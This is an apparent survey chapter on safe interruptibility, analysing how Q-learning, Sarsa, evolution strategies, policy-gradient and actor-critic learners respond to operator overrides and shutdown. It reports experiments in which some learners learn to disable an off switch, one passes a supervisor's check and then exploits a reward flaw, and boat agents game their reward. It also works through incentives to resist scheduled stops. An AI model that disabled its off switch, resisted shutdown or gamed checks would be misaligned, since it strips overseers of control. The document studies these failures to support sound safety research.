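| b | b | 1.80 | 1.80 |

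With interruptions, the best-scoring policies stay in s1, as the int-optimal policy does. An evolution strategy that finds one of them therefore fails Definition 6.

The evolution strategy also learns less than Sarsa does. Interrupted Sarsa still ranks a above b in s2, by 1.9 to 0.9. The evolution strategy gives the last two policies equal scores, because an agent that stays in s1 never uses its rule for s2. If someone placed that agent in s2 and disconnected the override, it might well take the wrong action.

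The repair for Sarsa can't be used for policy search, because there is no next action to redraw. Designers would have to change how they score each candidate policy, for example by running it without interruptions. Riedl and Harrison's method, which switches the agent to a simulation during interruptions, would do this if the simulation were accurate enough.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa, ordinary Sarsa, and UH-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that repeats its evaluations when the scores are noisy. They used two small grids adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

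In the Off-Switch grid, an interruption may freeze the agent on its way to the goal. The reward is −1 for each step and +50 for reaching the goal. Episodes last up to 100 steps, so an interrupted run ends with a return of −100. The agent therefore gets a much higher return on average if it takes the short detour to the button that disables the interruption.

In the Whisky-Gold grid, the whisky is on the direct path to the goal. After the agent drinks it, a random move replaces the agent's chosen move 90% of the time. Langlois and Everitt shrank this grid to four cells by two to speed up learning. Because random moves do less harm in such a small space, they also made 80% of those moves lead down or left, away from the goal.

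After 100 million training steps, the learners had split into two pairs:

| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The results agree with the theory, although Virtual Sarsa's probability of disabling the switch, averaged over 15 runs, rose again near the end of training, and individual runs switched back and forth between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this, probably correctly, to their fixed learning rate of 0.1, which they chose for this grid because with a declining rate the learner was extremely slow to learn how bad a permanent interruption is. A fixed rate violates a condition of the convergence theorem, so the late rise doesn't contradict the theorem. But anyone who trains with a fixed rate and stops at an arbitrary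 moment may end up with a policy that disables the switch.

The Off-Switch grid breaks another condition. To keep interruptions independent of history, Langlois and Everitt added a trap cell where the override always acts, so the agent never tries its own actions there. This doesn't harm Q-learning, because it values the corridor by the best action there, which is to walk on, and so doesn't need correct values for the trap.

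In a further test, a supervisor checked the agent's policy in simulation. Only the evolution strategy learned to pass the check and then exploit a flaw in the reward.

### Blind to overrides, blind to damage

None of the four learners did what a designer would want in both grids. The operator's override and the agent's drunkenness both make the executed action differ from the intended one, so a learner either ignores both or takes both into account. Langlois and Everitt conclude that an agent can behave well in both settings only if the designers choose, for each disturbance, whether it counts as a modified action or as part of the environment.

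As with Q-learning, the designers make this choice when they decide which action the learner records. They can make a disturbance part of the environment only when it depends on the action the policy chooses in the current state. This excludes a supervisor who judges the whole policy, because that judgement cannot be represented in a single state transition.

A real robot may face both problems at once. Suppose its override software sends commands to a motor that the robot can damage by driving too fast. The designers can record the command that the override sends to the motor. An interruption then counts as a different command, while a damaged motor makes every command work badly. Q-learning therefore learns to protect the motor without learning to avoid the override.

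Whisky is harder to handle because it scrambles the agent's choice before it reaches the override. A one-step learner can record the original choice and skip the update whenever an override takes effect. The remaining steps show what each choice leads to when the agent is drunk but uninterrupted. This works as long as the decision to interrupt does not depend on how the whisky changed the choice, and the agent still makes every choice infinitely often without interruption.

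### Policy gradients: which action gets the credit

Policy-gradient methods also adjust the policy's parameters, but they look inside each episode. The basic version, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. After an action a in state s, it changes the parameters by

α · G · (the gradient of log π(a | s)),

where G is the return that followed. Actions that preceded high returns become more likely. If nobody interrupts, the average update points in the direction that raises V(π) fastest.

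Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE only once, in a game with three actions that pay 1, 0 and −1. The override made an action less frequent the more the policy favoured it. REINFORCE ended up choosing the first two actions almost equally often and earned −0.54 on average. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa earned −0.46, and the evolution strategy earned 0.55. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work, and the override is too unusual for us to infer much about a stop button from these results.

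Nobody appears to have published a safe-interruptibility theorem for policy gradients, but we can derive what they do under ordinary interruptions from the update formula. The answer depends on which action the update credits. In the two-state example, with θ close to 1, the updates push the policy as follows:

| What the update credits | Push in s1 | Push in s2 |
|---|---|---|
| The intended action | towards b | towards a, but fading to nothing |
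| The executed action, with plain returns | towards b | towards b |
| The executed action, with returns measured against the state's average | towards b | towards a |
| The executed action, reweighted by importance | towards a, once the policy favours a in s2 | towards a |

### Crediting the intended action

When the learner credits the action it intended, the override becomes part of the environment, as it does with Q-learning. The usual policy-gradient argument applies to this altered environment, so the average update follows the gradient of V(INT^θ(π)), the return with interruptions. The learner therefore moves towards the same int-optimal policy as an evolution strategy does.

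In s1, the push towards a is proportional to the difference in value between a and b. Let x be the value of s1 under the interruptible policy. With θ close to 1, s2 is worth 0.5x, so the difference is

(1 + 0.25x) − (0.9 + 0.5x) = 0.1 − 0.25x.

Since x lies between 1.33 and 1.8, this is always negative, and the agent learns to avoid s2. In s2, intending a instead of b gains only 1 − θ, so the agent learns less about the right action there as the override becomes more reliable.

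Some engineers train robots this way on purpose. *FAITH* (2026) describes a controller that proposes actions and a safety filter that may replace them. PPO, a policy-gradient method, credits the proposed action with the return from the filtered run, which "lets the policy adapt to interventions". Adapting makes sense here because the filter stays in place after training, whereas safe interruptibility is meant for overrides that the agent should not adapt to.

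The fading signal also occurs in practice. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a training run that stalled after the filter mapped 55% of possible actions to a single one. The learned value varied by less than 0.001 across the range of actions, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run.

Moving the override from the environment into the policy, Orseau and Armstrong's first step, does not avoid these problems for some policy-gradient learners. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves this for filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the learner has a stochastic policy and learns values only for states, both arrangements produce identical parameters after every update. In both, the standard gradient estimate attributes the return to the action the learner chose, even if the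 filter replaced it. Moving the override protects Q-learning because it changes which table entry is updated, but these learners have no such table.

Markgraf and colleagues also discuss the usual remedy for the fading signal, a penalty that grows with the distance between the intended and the executed action. It teaches the agent to propose actions that the filter won't change. With a stop button, the same penalty would give the agent more reason to disable the button, because each interruption would further reduce its reward.

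### Crediting the executed action

Suppose the update credits the executed action instead, as it should in Q-learning. Let the policy have one adjustable number for each action in each state, with larger numbers giving higher probabilities (a softmax policy), and let ρ be the interruptible policy. The average push on the number for action a is then

ρ(a | s)·Q(s, a) − π(a | s)·V(s),

where Q and V are values under ρ. Without interruptions ρ equals π, and the push is positive exactly when a is better than average. With interruptions that no longer holds.

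Take s2 with θ = 0.9, a base policy that chooses a with probability 0.95, and values of 1.9 for a and 0.9 for b. The agent executes a with probability 0.095, so the state's average value is 0.995, and the push on a is

0.095 × 1.9 − 0.95 × 0.995 ≈ −0.76.

The policy learns to imitate the override because both actions lead to positive returns, so the update reinforces whichever one the agent executes, which is b nine times out of ten.

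Most implementations subtract the state's average value from the return before updating. The update to a then becomes 0.095 × (1.9 − 0.995) ≈ +0.09, which has the right sign. But the returns used to update the choice in s1 still include the effects of the override in s2. Like ordinary Sarsa, the agent therefore learns the right preference in s2 but also learns to avoid that state.

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, derive a more careful version for a mixture of the same form as INT^θ. They differentiate the probability of the executed action under the whole mixture. This multiplies each update by

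(1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s)/ρ(a | s),

which is the probability that the base policy, and not the override, chose the action. In the example, the factor is 1 for a and about 0.006 for b, so the imitation disappears. If the override always acts in some state, the factor there is 0 and the learner gets no signal at all, which Ma and colleagues describe as a mask on the updates.

Masking the interrupted steps still leaves the learner sensitive to interruptions. The mask covers only the choices that the override replaced. The reward lost to an interruption still counts against every earlier choice in the episode, and the update still follows the gradient of the return with interruptions.

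Masking also leaves the policy untrained in the states where people interrupt most often. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related warning that a policy trained on the actions a safety filter executes may come to rely on the filter.

### Reweighting by importance

Importance sampling can remove the effect of interruptions from the returns as well. If the learner multiplies each reward by the product of π/ρ over all actions up to that point, the average update equals the gradient of V(π), the return without interruptions. Once the policy favours a in s2, following this gradient also makes a more likely in s1, whatever θ is.

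The price is noise. When the override never chooses a, the agent executes a with probability (1 − θ)·π(a | s), so the weight for that decision is

π(a | s)/[(1 − θ)·π(a | s)] = 1/(1 − θ).

At θ = 0.99 this is 100, and the weights multiply along an episode. As with Monte Carlo learners, raising θ slowly limits the noise. For example, in episodes of limited length, the noise averages out if 1 − θ falls as 1/log n and the learning rate as 1/n, where n is the number of episodes.

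Even then, Definition 6 requires more. Following a gradient leads to a policy that no small change improves, but that policy may not be the best one. A learner that has almost stopped trying an action also learns very little about it. A proof of safe interruptibility would have to deal with both problems.

In *MInTRL*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) train language models using a second model that reviews a partly written answer up to four times and can replace a faulty step with a correction of up to 64 tokens, or word fragments. Although the corrections make up a small part of each answer, Chen and colleagues found these importance weights unsuitable because the ratios accumulate over the answer and can become highly unstable.

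Chen and colleagues instead fit the change in an answer's log-probability to its reward relative to the average reward of answers written without corrections. This target does not depend on who wrote each part of the answer, so in principle interventions change which answers the model learns from but not what it learns about each one, much as in Q-learning. In practice a network cannot fit every answer exactly, so which answers it learns from still matters. The researchers also want the model to benefit from the corrections, and they switch the corrections off after an early phase of training, whereas Definition 6 requires interruptions to become more reliable.

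### Giving the policy a critic that ignores interruptions

A better answer to the question from 2016 is to stop relying on the returns that the agent actually receives. Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, with the help of learned values, the critic. The critic can be a Safe Sarsa learner, which credits the executed action and draws the next one from the base policy. In each state, the actor can then use the update

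the sum over all actions a of π(a | s)·Q(s, a)·(the gradient of log π(a | s)).

Neither the critic's target nor this sum contains θ, and no importance weights are necessary.

In the two-state example, an accurate critic values a above b by 1 in s2, so the probability q of choosing a there rises towards 1. In s1, the value of a minus the value of b is 0.1 + 0.5q − 0.25·V(s1). Since V(s1) is at most 2, a has the higher value once q exceeds 0.8. The actor therefore learns the optimal action in both states, as long as it keeps exploring. A neural network complicates this because it uses the same parameters for every state. Interruptions change how often each state appears in the data, and therefore which states the network fits best.

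Ma and colleagues' algorithm already has this structure. A language model supervises a simulated robot and adjusts some of its actions. The critic learns from the adjusted actions, but its target averages over the actions the learner would take next. Their convergence proof uses a different target, in which the next action comes from the mixture of learner and supervisor. The proof also assumes that interventions never lower the expected return, which is often false for a stop button. The algorithm they implemented is therefore closer to safe interruptibility than the one in their theorem. However, their experiments measured how fast the robots learned, not whether the robots avoided the supervisor.

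A poorly designed critic can also teach a robot to seek interruptions. *Q-OIL* (2026) trains robots while people step in to correct them, and adds a bonus to the reward at each intervention to encourage exploration near the correction. With a single critic, the bonus would spread backwards and reinforce the mistakes that made the person step in. *Q-OIL* therefore uses a separate critic, trained on the task reward alone, to estimate everything that happens after the current step. The bonus still makes the corrected action more attractive, but it does not reward the robot for getting into situations that need correcting.

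## What the guarantees share, where they differ and what they assume

The learners covered so far differ in what they estimate, and this largely determines how interruptions affect them. Orseau and Armstrong proved the results in the table below for Q-learning, both forms of Sarsa and the universal agent. Armstrong proved the result for importance sampling, and the last row follows from Langlois and Everitt's analysis.

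| Learner | What it estimates | Environments | Exploration and θ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The optimal values | Finite MDPs where the agent can get from any state to any other | int-GLIE, θ_t → 1 | Safely interruptible, strong version |
| Safe Sarsa | The values of the base policy | As for Q-learning | As for Q-learning | Safely interruptible, strong version |
| Sarsa | The values of the interruptible policy | As for Q-learning | No schedule with θ_t → 1 helps | Fails even the weak version, because later overrides lower the values of earlier choices |
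| Monte Carlo, deleting interrupted episodes | The average return of the remaining episodes | Tasks with episodes | No schedule with θ_t → 1 helps | Fails, because deletion can remove the unlucky outcomes |
| Monte Carlo, importance sampling | The values of one fixed base policy | Tasks with episodes | The base policy can reach every state-action pair; θ_n = 1 − 1/log n in episode n | Correct values, but no proof that the policy becomes optimal |
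| Universal agent | Which listed environment fits its history | All deterministic computable environments | Random phases start with probability about 1/(2√t); θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t + 1) | Safely interruptible, weak version |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of whole policies, including interruptions | MDPs | No schedule with θ_t → 1 helps | Fails, because the scores include the reward lost to interruptions |

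In every row with a positive result, the quantity the learner estimates does not depend on θ. Interruptions affect how quickly the estimates improve but not the values they converge to.

The schedules differ because some learners need longer uninterrupted runs than others. Q-learning can use a single uninterrupted decision, importance sampling needs several in the same episode, and the universal agent needs arbitrarily long runs. If an override always tries to act and θ = 0.99, the chance that a decision goes uninterrupted is 1 in 100, and the chance that five in a row do is 1 in 10 billion.

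The guarantee also gets weaker as the class of environments grows. The universal agent handles infinitely many states and traps, but it is optimal only on average, and nobody can build it. The learners that people can build depend on stronger assumptions, each of which can fail in practice.

### Getting back from anywhere

The theorems about Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent shutdown. Once someone has switched a robot off for good, none of its actions can change its state, so it can't try every action infinitely often. It still meets Definition 6, but only trivially, since no policy could earn more from a robot that is off. The theorems therefore leave open whether the robot had learned to avoid the switch beforehand.

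An override can imitate a shutdown by making the robot stand still, but not permanently, because the guarantees require interruptions to fail occasionally. Designers who need a permanent shutdown have to build a separate off switch.

A single robot learns little from its own permanent shutdown, because it makes no updates afterwards. But designers may train many robots with one shared table, or restart a simulated robot after each shutdown. The learner then experiences shutdown many times and can learn to avoid it.

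The guarantee for the universal agent does not require a way back from every state, but because the agent never stops exploring, it will eventually do irreversible damage if it regularly has the chance.

### Overriding the agent without ending the episode

When an episode ends, no reward can follow, so Q-learning's last target is r, without the usual estimate of future reward. An interruption that ends the episode therefore changes the target, while an override does not change the target because the agent continues from the next state.

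In the two-state example from Theorem 8, suppose the operator doesn't override the agent in s2 but sometimes ends the episode as it arrives there. Let p be the probability of this. An agent that stays in s1 earns 1.8, and s2 is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.9 to it if the episode continues. Going to s2 once is therefore worth

1 + 0.5 × (1 − p) × 1.9 = 1.95 − 0.95p.

This is less than 1.8 when p exceeds about 0.16. Q-learning then learns to stay in s1, although no override in s2 could cause this as long as Q-learning kept exploring.

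A learner can also have an incentive to end an episode. *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out that if shutdown means a return of 0, an agent can gain by preventing shutdown when it expects positive rewards, or by causing shutdown when it expects negative ones. For example, a robot that receives a reward of −1 for every step of a long job would do better to get itself switched off.

Möhn tested interruptions of this kind in the notebook *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*. The task was cart-pole, in which a learner balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. In the interrupted version, the episode ended whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right of the centre. Möhn ran Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), which is Sarsa with eligibility traces, on both versions of the task. Each had at least 156 training rounds of 200 episodes, with at most 500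 steps per episode.

| Learner | Mean position, interrupted | Mean position, uninterrupted | Shift to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.116 | −0.056 | 0.060 |
| Q-learning | −0.160 | −0.074 | 0.087 |

Both learners kept the cart further left when interruptions were possible, and Q-learning shifted more than Sarsa(λ). This does not contradict the theorem about Q-learning, because ending an episode gives both learners a reason to stay away from the line. The shifts are also small compared with the standard deviation of the cart's position in the uninterrupted runs, which was 0.45 to 0.49, five to eight times the size of the shift.

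Möhn drew no firm conclusion and reported having "more questions than answers". The distribution of positions took a long time to settle, and for Q-learning it was stable for six million steps before changing again. An earlier version of the experiment had seemed clearer, but Armstrong found a flaw in the counting. Möhn, posting on LessWrong as rmoehn, explained that an uninterrupted cart could cross the line, come back and add more steps to its total, while an interrupted cart could not. This would have made even a learner unaffected by interruptions seem to prefer the left. The figures above exclude everything after the first crossing.

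Möhn suggested repeating the test with the interruption scheme from the 2016 paper, which would push the cart back and let the episode continue. If the episode has to end, the software for a one-step learner can record that a person stopped the run and use the normal target r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b) for the last step instead of r alone. The interruption then doesn't affect the target, although the learner still needs some runs that continue past s′ to estimate that state's value.

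### A separate entry for every state

Q-learning's proof relies on a table in which changing one entry doesn't change the others. Cart-pole has too many states for a table, since the cart's position can be any number within a range. Most practical learners use function approximation, which calculates estimates from a limited set of adjustable weights. In the linear version, each state-action pair has a list of features, and its estimate is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Pairs with features in common share weights, so an update for one pair changes the estimates for others.

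Q-learning can become unstable when it uses function approximation instead of a table. In 1995, Leemon Baird published a counterexample in which the weights diverge. Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Online Off-policy Prediction* that this can happen when a learner combines function approximation, data from a policy other than the one it is learning about, and targets that contain its own estimates. Q-learning under interruptions has all three when it uses function approximation.

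A small example shows how interruptions alone can cause the problem. A robot drives from a corridor into a hall, where it either carries on or turns back. Either choice ends the episode. Every reward is 0, so every correct value is 0. The estimated values of entering the hall and carrying on are w and 2w, where w is a shared weight. Turning back has its own weight, which is already 0. The weight w starts at 1, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01.

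- Entering the hall has the target 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. This is more than the estimate w, so the update raises w by 0.8%.
- Carrying on has the target 0. This is less than the estimate 2w, so the update lowers w by 4%.

Without interruptions, the robot usually enters the hall and carries on in every episode, and w shrinks to 0, the correct value. If an override in the hall makes the robot turn back, the robot still enters the hall in every episode but rarely carries on. Once the override takes effect in more than about 80% of episodes, w grows without limit.

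Safe Sarsa also diverges, because its target still uses the action that the base policy would have taken in the hall. Ordinary Sarsa doesn't diverge, because after an interruption its target for entering the hall is 0.9 × 0 = 0, which lowers w. In this example, interruptions therefore destabilize only the two learners that are safely interruptible when they store values in a table.

*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves that the average squared size of the weights in linear Q-learning stays bounded, without any change to the update rule, if the agent mostly follows its own estimates. The agent uses a smoothed ε-greedy rule, which usually favors actions with higher estimates and explores at random with a sufficiently small probability. An override breaks the condition that the agent mostly follows its estimates, because it can keep the agent from its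 preferred action however high the estimate is.

Even without interruptions, this learner's weights may never converge to a single limit. Liu and colleagues prove only that the weights approach a bounded set, whereas a tabular learner converges to the optimal values. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the weights as chattering within such a set, and says they generally can't converge to a single limit without strong assumptions or changes to the algorithm.

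Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove convergence to a single limit when a fixed policy generates the data. The policy must take often enough every action that might turn out to be greedy, and they concede that this condition will "seldom be met in practice". Interruptions make it harder to meet. If every state-action pair has its own feature, as in a table, the agent must take each action in each state with a probability above 2γ². With two actions, this is possible only if γ is below 0.5. If an override excludes one action almost completely, the condition cannot be met for any fixed γ above 0. A table can converge without meeting the condition, so it is much stricter than necessary, but it cannot be used to extend the theorem about Q-learning.

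Sarsa is more likely to converge with function approximation, but only if it learns about the policy it is following. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (Kim and Laber, 2026) reviews earlier results showing that linear Sarsa can chatter with an ε-greedy policy but converges to a single limit if the policy changes gradually enough as the estimates change. The paper also proves error bounds for a variant that automatically takes smaller steps when the features are large, which lets it tolerate much higher learning rates.

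The on-policy results could cover ordinary Sarsa under interruptions. Frequent interruptions even help, because they make the agent's behaviour depend less on its changing estimates. But the learner would converge to values that include the interruptions, which is why tabular Sarsa is not safely interruptible. Safe Sarsa removes the interruptions from its target by evaluating a policy it does not follow, so the on-policy results do not apply to it.

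### Convergence to a limit that depends on the operator

Designers can restore convergence by changing the algorithm. One common change is to add a target network, an occasionally updated copy of the weights that the learner uses to calculate its targets. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) notes that one earlier set of convergent algorithms with target networks also limits and penalises the weights, so they converge to a modified solution instead of the one that plain linear Q-learning is meant to find.

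*Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) builds stability into how the learner represents its estimates. The learner combines and compresses them in steps that never increase the largest difference between two sets of estimates. The Bellman operator therefore remains a contraction, and the estimates have a single limit, which approximates the optimal values as closely as the representation allows.

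None of these methods makes the limit independent of interruptions. In Wang's method, the compression step weights each state-action pair by how often the data-generating policy visits it. The limit that Melo and colleagues describe is the best available fit under the same kind of weights. Interruptions change how often the agent visits each pair, so they generally change the limit too.

Suppose a robot works equally often in a wide aisle, where carrying a box earns a reward of 1, and a narrow aisle, where it earns 0.2. Sorting earns 0.7 in both. If the robot keeps a table with a separate value for each action in each aisle, it learns to carry in the wide aisle and sort in the narrow one. If it has to use a single weight for carrying in both aisles, its estimate is the average, 0.6, and it sorts everywhere. But if an operator then stops it from carrying in the narrow aisle, almost all the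 data about carrying come from the wide aisle. The estimate rises towards 1, and the robot tries to carry everywhere, including in the narrow aisle where the operator keeps stopping it.

Reweighting can correct for this in principle. Ghiassian and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correction for learners that evaluate a fixed policy:

- In the "excursion" approach, the learner asks what the target policy would earn starting from the states that the agent actually visits. Definition 6 uses the same comparison.
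- In the "alternative life" approach, the learner reweights its entire history, as if the target policy had always been in control.

A tabular learner can use the first approach safely, because its estimate for one state doesn't depend on how often it visits the others. When states share weights, only the alternative-life correction would make the limit independent of the operator. That correction multiplies importance ratios over the agent's whole past, so it is even noisier than importance sampling within one episode.

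Neural-network learners often work well without these guarantees. *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports results for two in its off-switch environment, each with two hidden layers of 100 units. A2C, a policy-gradient learner with a critic, learned to press the button that disables the interruption. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning and was modified to credit the executed action, did not. Each agent had 20 training runs of a million steps, and the results exclude the worst quarter of the runs. This supports the idea that the difference between learners can persist under function approximation, but the grid was small enough for a tabular learner.

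### Seeing the whole state

The theorems about MDPs also assume that the agent's state contains everything that matters. The simulated drone that Conrad and colleagues studied had much less information. It could track at most three nearby aircraft, and it saw the direction of its destination for only 5 of every 45 steps. A network without memory reached the destination in about 10% of flights with three other aircraft, while a network with memory could be trained with ten other aircraft.

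Interruptions can also affect behaviour through an agent's memory. A trained Q-learner that sees the whole state chooses its action from that state alone, so after an override it acts as it would have if it had reached the state by itself. The drone's choice also depends on its memory, which the override has disturbed.

To separate the effect on memory from the change of position, Conrad and colleagues put the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted flight at the moment of handback. The drone's position and current observation stayed the same, but the collision rate afterwards rose by 4.6%. The altered memory changes the drone's commands, which change its path and what it observes next. Those observations go back into the memory, so the disturbance can continue after its original cause has ended.

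Long overrides did the most harm. With a single override of 20 steps, the interrupted flight failed and the matching uninterrupted flight succeeded in about 48% of pairs. With four overrides of 5 steps each, this happened in about 30% of pairs. Wiping the drone's memory when control was handed back made collisions more frequent, because the drone also lost information it needed.

The three redesigned networks reduced the collision rate after handback from 15% to between 4% and 6%. In a small test where a human operator interrupted 40 flights for each network, they also reduced the share of flights that failed because of the interruption from about 65% to between 21% and 25%. The evidence is limited because the drones flew in a simplified two-dimensional world and the second test had only one operator.

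All of this happens in deployment, which the theorems do not address. A different update rule or a slower schedule for θ_t cannot help there, because the network's weights no longer change.

### The right reward

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has designed "a correct reward function for the task". If the reward is wrong, a safely interruptible learner goes back to the behaviour that made people interrupt it.

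The boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* has a reward of this kind. The boat is supposed to complete laps of a track and receives a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can collect just as much by moving back and forth on one tile, and both A2C and Rainbow learned to do this. Suppose an operator took control whenever the boat turned back. With enough exploration, Q-learning would converge to the same values as before, even after thousands of corrections, so the boat could turn back again as soon as the operator stopped intervening.

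Ordinary Sarsa sometimes does better in such cases. Suppose the operator interrupts in s2 of the two-state example because the agent does damage there that the reward doesn't account for. Sarsa learns to stay in s1, as the operator would want, while Q-learning keeps going to s2. But Sarsa avoids s2 only because interruptions reduce its reward. If it could disable the override with little loss of reward, it would learn to do that and then go to s2.

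In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a robot that is uncertain about what people want and treats a decision to switch it off as evidence. Suppose the robot has a plan that it thinks is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it goes ahead regardless, its expected value is 2. If it lets a person who knows the true value decide, the person stops the plan if it is bad, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a positive reason to keep its off switch working, which safe interruptibility does not provide.

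This reason depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, the robot expects 6 − 10e from deferring, so it should defer only if e is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, it expects 9 from going ahead and 9.5 − 10e from deferring, so it should defer only if e is below 0.05.

The 2016 theorems, however, were meant for a narrower problem. They keep interruptions from distorting a task that the designers have already specified well, where treating every interruption as evidence about the task would be a mistake. An operator might stop a robot to let a visitor pass, or to borrow it for another job. Neither shows that carrying boxes is undesirable, and a robot that concluded this would end up sorting boxes indoors, as in the original warehouse problem. Whether an agent should learn from an interruption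 depends on why it happened, which the stop signal alone doesn't show.

The assumption that the reward is correct fits training better than long-term use. A learner with the right reward still makes mistakes while it explores, and people have good reasons to stop it. Once the learner has found the optimal policy, an override within the framework can only reduce its reward or leave it the same. Yet Definition 6 requires the override to become more reliable over time. Apart from borrowing the agent for other work, the main use of a highly reliable override on a fully trained agent is to guard against a mistake in the reward or in the model of the environment.

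Safe interruptibility is still useful if the reward turns out to be wrong. The override still works, and the learner has gained no incentive to avoid it, so the operator can keep stopping the harmful behaviour while the designers correct the reward. They can use the record of interruptions to decide what to change. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests training a model of the reward from human feedback, which could also teach the agent that disabling an interruption mechanism is bad. The interruptions would then influence the agent through a reward that people can inspect, rather than as an accidental effect of the learning rule.

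### Interruptions announced in advance

Orseau and Armstrong close with scheduled interruptions, which their definition handles badly. A robot might stop for an hour every night at 2 a.m., or receive notice that someone will need it at a certain time. People would want it to accept the interruption, but also to prepare so that its current work suffers as little as possible. Orseau and Armstrong write that this "may require a completely different solution".

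The interruption scheme can express a timetable. For example, to interrupt a robot between 2 and 3 a.m., the initiation function returns 1 during that hour, and the robot's state includes the time. Scheduled interruptions are still difficult to handle because a safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Suppose at 1:58 the robot can start a five-minute delivery for a reward of 1, or park for 0. If it starts, the interruption will leave its box in a doorway, for a penalty of 2. Q-learning values starting at about 1, as if the robot will finish the delivery, so the robot starts. An agent that planned for the interruption would expect −2 from starting, so it would park. But if it could also block the stop signal for a penalty of 0.5, it would expect 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from blocking the signal and finishing the delivery. That is better than parking, so planning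 for the interruption also gives the agent a reason to resist it.

If the robot cannot affect the clock or the signal, designers can make the nightly stop part of the environment, and Q-learning will learn to park in time. Otherwise, the robot has to plan for the interruption but ignore any influence it has over whether the interruption happens. Carey and Everitt's causal indifference comes close to this, because a causally indifferent agent prepares for a stop instruction and gains nothing by preventing one.
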